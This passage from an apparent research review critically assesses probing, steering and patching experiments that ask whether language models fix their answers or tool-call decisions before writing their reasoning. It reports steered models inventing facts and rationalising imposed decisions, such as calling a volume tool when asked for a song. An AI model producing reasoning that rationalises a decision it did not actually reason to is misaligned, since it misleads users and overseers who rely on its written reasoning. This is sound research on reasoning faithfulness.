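The layers above $l$ then process the new state, and later tokens can attend to the results. The inserted state may still not fit its new context, because it comes from a different position and often a different prompt. Here too, inserting a random vector of the same length shows how much of the effect comes from the disruption alone.

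### Able to change the answer, or normally used

Even a well-controlled intervention may show only that a signal can change the answer, not that it normally does. Suppose a model answers "yes" whenever $a + b$ is positive. The signal $a$ forms before the reasoning and lies between −0.5 and 0.5, while $b$ comes from the written steps and is either −3 or 3. Both depend on the question and usually have the same sign, so a probe for $a$ predicts the answer well. But $b$ is always larger in magnitude, so its sign alone determines the answer. Adding 8 to $a$ would still turn every "no" into a "yes".

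Setting $a$ to zero or swapping its natural values between two questions would expose this, since no answer would change. But these tests can miss information that the model uses, because the model may have a second copy of it, as Liang and Pan's model did when it could get an intermediate value from several of its vectors. The intervention itself may also be ineffective, like Han and colleagues' first attempt at steering, which changed nothing even where the model states its answer.

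### Steering an answer that is readable before the reasoning

Cox and colleagues tested two sizes of Gemma 2 and three of Qwen 2.5 on four yes-or-no tasks. The models had to judge whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether an action was socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport was plausible, and whether a statement fitted a description of how objects were ordered. The probe used the hidden state at the last token before the reasoning, which is the colon in "Let's think step by step:".

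They also tested how much the answers depended on the text. For each model and task, they took 50 correct answers and replaced the reasoning with three dots. Separately, they had GPT-5 slightly edit the model's reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives the range across the five models, except in the third column, which gives the average.

| Task | Probe's AUC | Accuracy gained by reasoning | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, misleading reasoning |
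|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 1.2 points | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | −0.2 points | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 9.4 points | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 9.7 points | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On sports, four of the five AUCs were above 0.9. On anachronisms, probes predicted the answer almost perfectly before the reasoning began, and the models could usually give it without the reasoning. Yet misleading text changed more than half of the answers, so an answer that probes can predict early can still change.

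Cox and colleagues attribute the low AUCs on logical deduction to models working out those answers as they write. Their own results fit this explanation poorly. Reasoning helped almost as much on sports, where the answers were much easier to decode. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning (24 points) and had the highest AUC, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest. Removing the reasoning also changed few logic answers. The models may often work out these answers directly from the question when they give their final answer, in which case neither the reasoning text nor the hidden state before it would need to contain the answer. The labels may also be noisy, since some answers would change if sampled again.

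Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and steered it toward the wrong answer, with strengths of up to 20 times $w$. As a control, they used a new random vector for each question, perpendicular to $w$ and of the same length. Steering along $w$ changed more answers than the control for every model and task. The gap was widest in the two largest models, mainly because random steering affected them less. The control tended to level off at around 50%, as expected from guessing.

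These are very large pushes. If the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.99 means the class averages are about 3.3 standard deviations apart. A strength of 8, which the paper uses in its main example, moves a state by about 26 standard deviations. Hidden states later in the reply may vary more than those at the colon, so the push may be less extreme there. Still, at high strengths, replies were often so unreadable that the researchers couldn't extract an answer, and most of their tests ended early for this reason. The rates of changed answers cover only the replies that remained readable.

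In the main example, Gemma or Qwen has to judge a sentence about Lionel Messi and a basketball move, and under steering the reasoning calls Messi a basketball player, which makes the sentence plausible. In another case, Gemma 2 2B correctly restated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini sort the steered wrong answers into categories. In a random sample of 200, it gave these labels:

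| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | 5 | 40 |
| Some premise false | 47 | 108 |

When GPT-5-mini labelled the same 200 cases again, 81.5% kept their label.

Cox and colleagues argue that the invented premises are evidence against a general breakdown, because a model has to choose premises that fit the steered answer. They add that the unsupported conclusions show the answer changing without support from the text. Both arguments have some merit, but more than half of the sample combined a false premise with a conclusion that didn't follow, as we would expect if steering had damaged the model's reasoning. The share of these cases also rose with steering strength.

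The experiment shows less about the state *before* the reasoning than its design suggests. Cox and colleagues added the vector at every token after the prompt, so they never altered the state that their probe had read, but they did alter the states at the tokens where the model picks its option. Because the options were in random order, the vector can't work just by favouring "A" or "B", but it could still favour whichever option means "yes". That effect alone may explain an unsupported conclusion. When the model invents a premise about Messi, the vector may be making everything seem plausible as the model writes.

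Cox and colleagues acknowledge the first possibility and take no position on whether they changed an answer the model had already reached. They found a direction in the hidden states before the reasoning that can influence the text and answer that follow. To test whether the early state has that influence, they could have changed the hidden state only at the last token of the prompt. They could also have stopped changing the hidden states just before the answer, to measure how much of the effect runs through the reasoning.

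They also ran the experiment on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The AUC was above 0.9 only for anachronisms, and steering changed hardly any more answers than the control, even on that task. They speculate that reasoning models depend more on the text they write. But a method that works on ordinary models may fail on this one because it is a mixture of experts, meaning it routes each token through only some of its feed-forward parts.

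### Decisions to call a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, steered two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They left out a third, GPT-OSS 20B, because they thought its design required a different technique. They looked at whether the model would call a tool, such as a function that looks up the weather, or reply in text, rather than at which answer it gave. Both of their benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, include requests that the available tools can't fulfil.

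Linear probes predicted the decision before the first reasoning token with an AUC above 0.9 on both benchmarks for both models, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. The AUC was lower about 5% of the way into the trace, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The decisions predicted before and after the reasoning agreed more than 80% of the time.

The early scores may partly reflect obvious features of the prompt. In When2Call, the list of tools can be empty, which rules out a call. The BFCL questions come from two collections, one where no tool fits the request and one where a tool does, so a probe might succeed by detecting which collection a prompt resembles. Esakkiraja and colleagues report no text-only baseline that would show how much of the scores these cues could explain.

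They suggest that the dip reflects uncertainty introduced by the reasoning, but it could also be an artefact of reading single tokens. Just before the reasoning, every prompt ends the same way, so the hidden states are easy to compare. Five percent of the way through, one trace may be at a comma and another at the name of a function, and that variation makes linear probing harder.

To make a steering vector, they took hidden states from just before the reasoning and subtracted the average "no tool" state from the average "tool" state. They added multiples of this vector while the model processed the prompt and while it wrote. The table gives the share of decisions that changed at the strongest setting, with each percentage based on 100 new examples. The strongest setting was 12 times the vector, or 30 times for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, where the hidden states have much larger norms.

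| Model and benchmark | Call suppressed | Call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call, reasoning off | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL, reasoning off | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A true-or-false direction of similar length, taken from an unrelated logic task, changed no decisions. This is a better control than a random vector, and it makes general damage an unlikely explanation for the changes.

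It is less certain that the models ordinarily use this signal to decide. At a strength of 4, or four times the natural gap between the two averages, steering changed only 3–16% of decisions with reasoning on (excluding GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, where the lowest strength tested was 10). Steering by only the natural gap would presumably change even fewer. Steering also worked better on Qwen3-4B when it reasoned first, which one wouldn't expect if the decision were fixed before the reasoning. The vector probably works partly by altering the reasoning trace, which then affects the decision, although a longer reply also gives the vector more tokens to act on.

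The lengths of the unsteered traces also suggest that steering changes decisions that were already close. In all eight combinations of model, benchmark and direction, the examples whose decisions changed had longer unsteered traces on average, though in one combination the difference was tiny. When steering suppressed tool calls in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, for instance, the unsteered traces averaged 537 tokens for decisions that changed and 208 for those that didn't. This is consistent with Zur and colleagues' finding that models are easiest to steer when they are uncertain.

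Esakkiraja and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare each steered reply with the original. Adding up the changed decisions on which the two judges agreed gives:

| What the steered text does | Call induced | Call suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Invents facts, values or intentions | 108 | 4 |
| Notes a constraint, then dismisses it | 48 | 0 |
| Hesitates at length | 0 | 29 |
| Wavers between actions | 4 | 32 |
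| Argues smoothly for the new action | 1 | 23 |

In one example of a tool call induced by steering, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B responds that it can't play music. With steering, it generates reasoning that leads to a call setting the volume to 100.

Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the text often rationalises the imposed decision. That describes the text well when steering induced a call, but it's hard to see what else the text could do when no tool fits, since any argument for calling one has to invent something or dismiss an objection. When steering suppressed a call, the text mostly expressed hesitation or went back and forth. Asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen3-4B questioned whether the tool also needed the name of the state, and ended up asking the user for more information. A reader could follow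 the steps in that trace from the doubt to the decision not to call the tool.

### Rescuing a wrong answer with one hidden state

Patching can also test whether a trace's hidden states contain a solution that the text never reached. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,319 GSM8K word problems with two prompts, one for step-by-step reasoning and one for only the final number. They replaced the hidden state at the last token of the second prompt with a hidden state from the written chain, then let the model continue for up to 400 tokens. They repeated this for every token of the chain and about half of the layers.

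| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with direct prompt | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Accuracy with written reasoning | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| At least one patch gives the correct answer | 99.5% | 99.7% |

For Llama, at least one patch rescued all but six of the 211 questions that its chain had got wrong.

The last row is less impressive than it looks because each question gets so many patches, roughly 2,700 for Llama, whose chains average about 170 tokens. If each patch had an independent 1% chance of producing the correct answer, at least one would almost certainly succeed.

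Mehrafarin and colleagues checked whether the content of the states mattered by rotating them toward random directions while keeping their length. They applied this to about 65,000 patches that had succeeded on 100 questions:

| Cosine between the altered state and the original | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that still gave the correct answer | 100% | 82.5% | 67.0% | 33.3% | 20.7% |

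Success falls steadily as the state loses its original direction, so the state's content clearly matters. But purely random vectors still succeeded about 135 times per question on average. Unless a few easy questions account for most of those successes, random vectors would also have succeeded at least once on many questions.

How can a random vector solve a word problem? It probably doesn't have to. The direct prompt tells the model not to show its steps, and disrupting the last token of that prompt may be enough for the model to ignore the instruction. The question is still there for it to attend to, so it can work out the answer afresh. Llama's success rate depended heavily on what it wrote after the patch:

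| Llama's output after the patch | Correct |
|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 62.5% |
| Mostly equations | 51.8% |
| One short step | 36.6% |
| Only an answer | 10.8% |

When the model gave only an answer, patching raised accuracy only slightly above the direct prompt's 8.7%. If the states usually contained the finished solution, these replies should have been correct much more often. Patches from the last quarter of the chain did somewhat better, at 15.3%, so some late states probably contain the answer.

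The location of the most useful states also fits this explanation. Patches from the first quarter of the chain succeeded most often, before the model had written most of its calculations. With enough room to write, the best single combination of position and layer in that quarter rescued 80% of questions, close to the 84.6% that Llama achieves by reasoning normally. In Llama, 41.8% of patches from verbs succeeded, compared with 13.2% of patches from the numbers going into a calculation. A state from the middle of a sentence seems to make the model continue in prose and so reason, while a state from a number mostly makes it output a number and stop.

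In one of the rescued questions, three cats each eat 60 grams of food twice a day, and Llama has to work out how long 720 grams will last. Its original chain left out the number of cats and gave an answer of 6 days. The successful patch used the state at the word "need", around the thirteenth token of the chain. After the patch, Llama wrote out a new calculation, multiplied by three and answered 2. The rescue shows that Llama could solve the problem on another attempt. It is no evidence that Llama had secretly computed the right answer the first time, because the original chain hadn't yet reached its mistake at "need".

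Successful patches were also much more common when the original chain was correct. Mehrafarin and colleagues take this to mean that correct chains carry the solution more widely. Question difficulty could also explain this, since a model that solves an easy problem once will usually solve it again after a patch.

Two more controls would help distinguish stored solutions from fresh attempts. Researchers could patch in a state from the chain of a *different* question, which could encourage the model to reason but couldn't supply the answer. They could also sample many ordinary chains for each question and count how many questions get at least one correct chain. To find out what the original chain had computed, they would have to change a state inside that chain and see whether its later steps change, as Kudo and colleagues did with arithmetic problems.

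### A direction for each question

Mehrafarin and Konstas extended the patching experiment to 25 tasks and used its results to build a direction for each question. They averaged the states whose patches had given the correct answer ($c^+$) and those whose patches had failed ($c^-$). They then turned the last state $z$ of the direct prompt to point along a combination of the two, without changing its length:

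$$d = c^+ - 0.5\,c^-, \qquad z \leftarrow \lVert z\rVert\,\frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert}$$

The two averages are only about 27° apart in Llama and 21° in Qwen, so a state pointing along $c^+$ is also fairly close to $c^-$. Subtracting half of $c^-$ moves the target further from the failures. The researchers made this change once, before the model wrote anything.

| Last state of the direct prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
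|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 46% | 52% |
| Turned toward $d$ | 85% | 86% |
| Turned toward $c^+$ | 80% | 82% |
| Turned toward $c^-$ | 9% | 16% |
| Turned toward the average $d$ for the task | 46% | 50% |

With written reasoning, Llama scored 69% and Qwen scored 77%, using about 200 tokens or more, compared with 19 tokens with the direction $d$. With $d$, Llama also correctly answered 64% of the questions it got wrong with both prompts, and Qwen correctly answered 70% of the questions it got wrong with both.

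Mehrafarin and Konstas conclude that, for most questions, some direction leads the model to the correct answer by a much shorter route. Such directions do exist, but finding them requires knowing the correct answer. If the answer to a true-or-false question is "true", a patch counts as successful when it makes the model say "true". Averaging the successful states then gives a direction that makes the model say "true", and this would work whether or not the model had worked out the answer.

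The results for $c^-$ support this concern. On five of Llama's six two-option tasks, turning the state toward $c^-$ reduced accuracy to 5–11%. If the state simply held no information about the answer, the model should get about half of these questions right. Unreadable replies counted as wrong and may explain part of the drop, but $c^-$ seems to push the model toward the wrong option about as effectively as $c^+$ does toward the right one. A direct test would be to pick a wrong answer, collect the states that produce it, and see whether the resulting direction works just as well.

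Arithmetic provides better evidence for the directions, because the answers are open-ended and the models wrote out short calculations. Llama used an average of 39 tokens on GSM8K, compared with 3 on true-or-false logic expressions. Some of the gain doesn't depend on the question, because a single direction averaged over the whole task raised Llama's accuracy from 9% to 32% on GSM8K and from nearly zero to 48% on multi-step arithmetic. This direction presumably makes the model more likely to write out its steps. Each question's own direction raised accuracy to 86% and 82%, but those directions again had the benefit of the correct answer.

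When Mehrafarin and Konstas turned the state fully toward $c^+$ at every generated token instead of once, accuracy fell to 6% for both models. The length of the inserted vector mattered far less. Replacing the state with a vector along $d$ at half to four times its usual length kept accuracy between 83% and 87%. This doesn't show that long vectors are safe in ordinary steering, where the vector is added to a hidden state that also holds other information the model needs.

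Mehrafarin and Konstas hope to train models to find these directions without a written chain or a known answer. In a first attempt, they trained a predictor to estimate the direction from the direct prompt alone, but accuracy stayed at the level of direct prompting.
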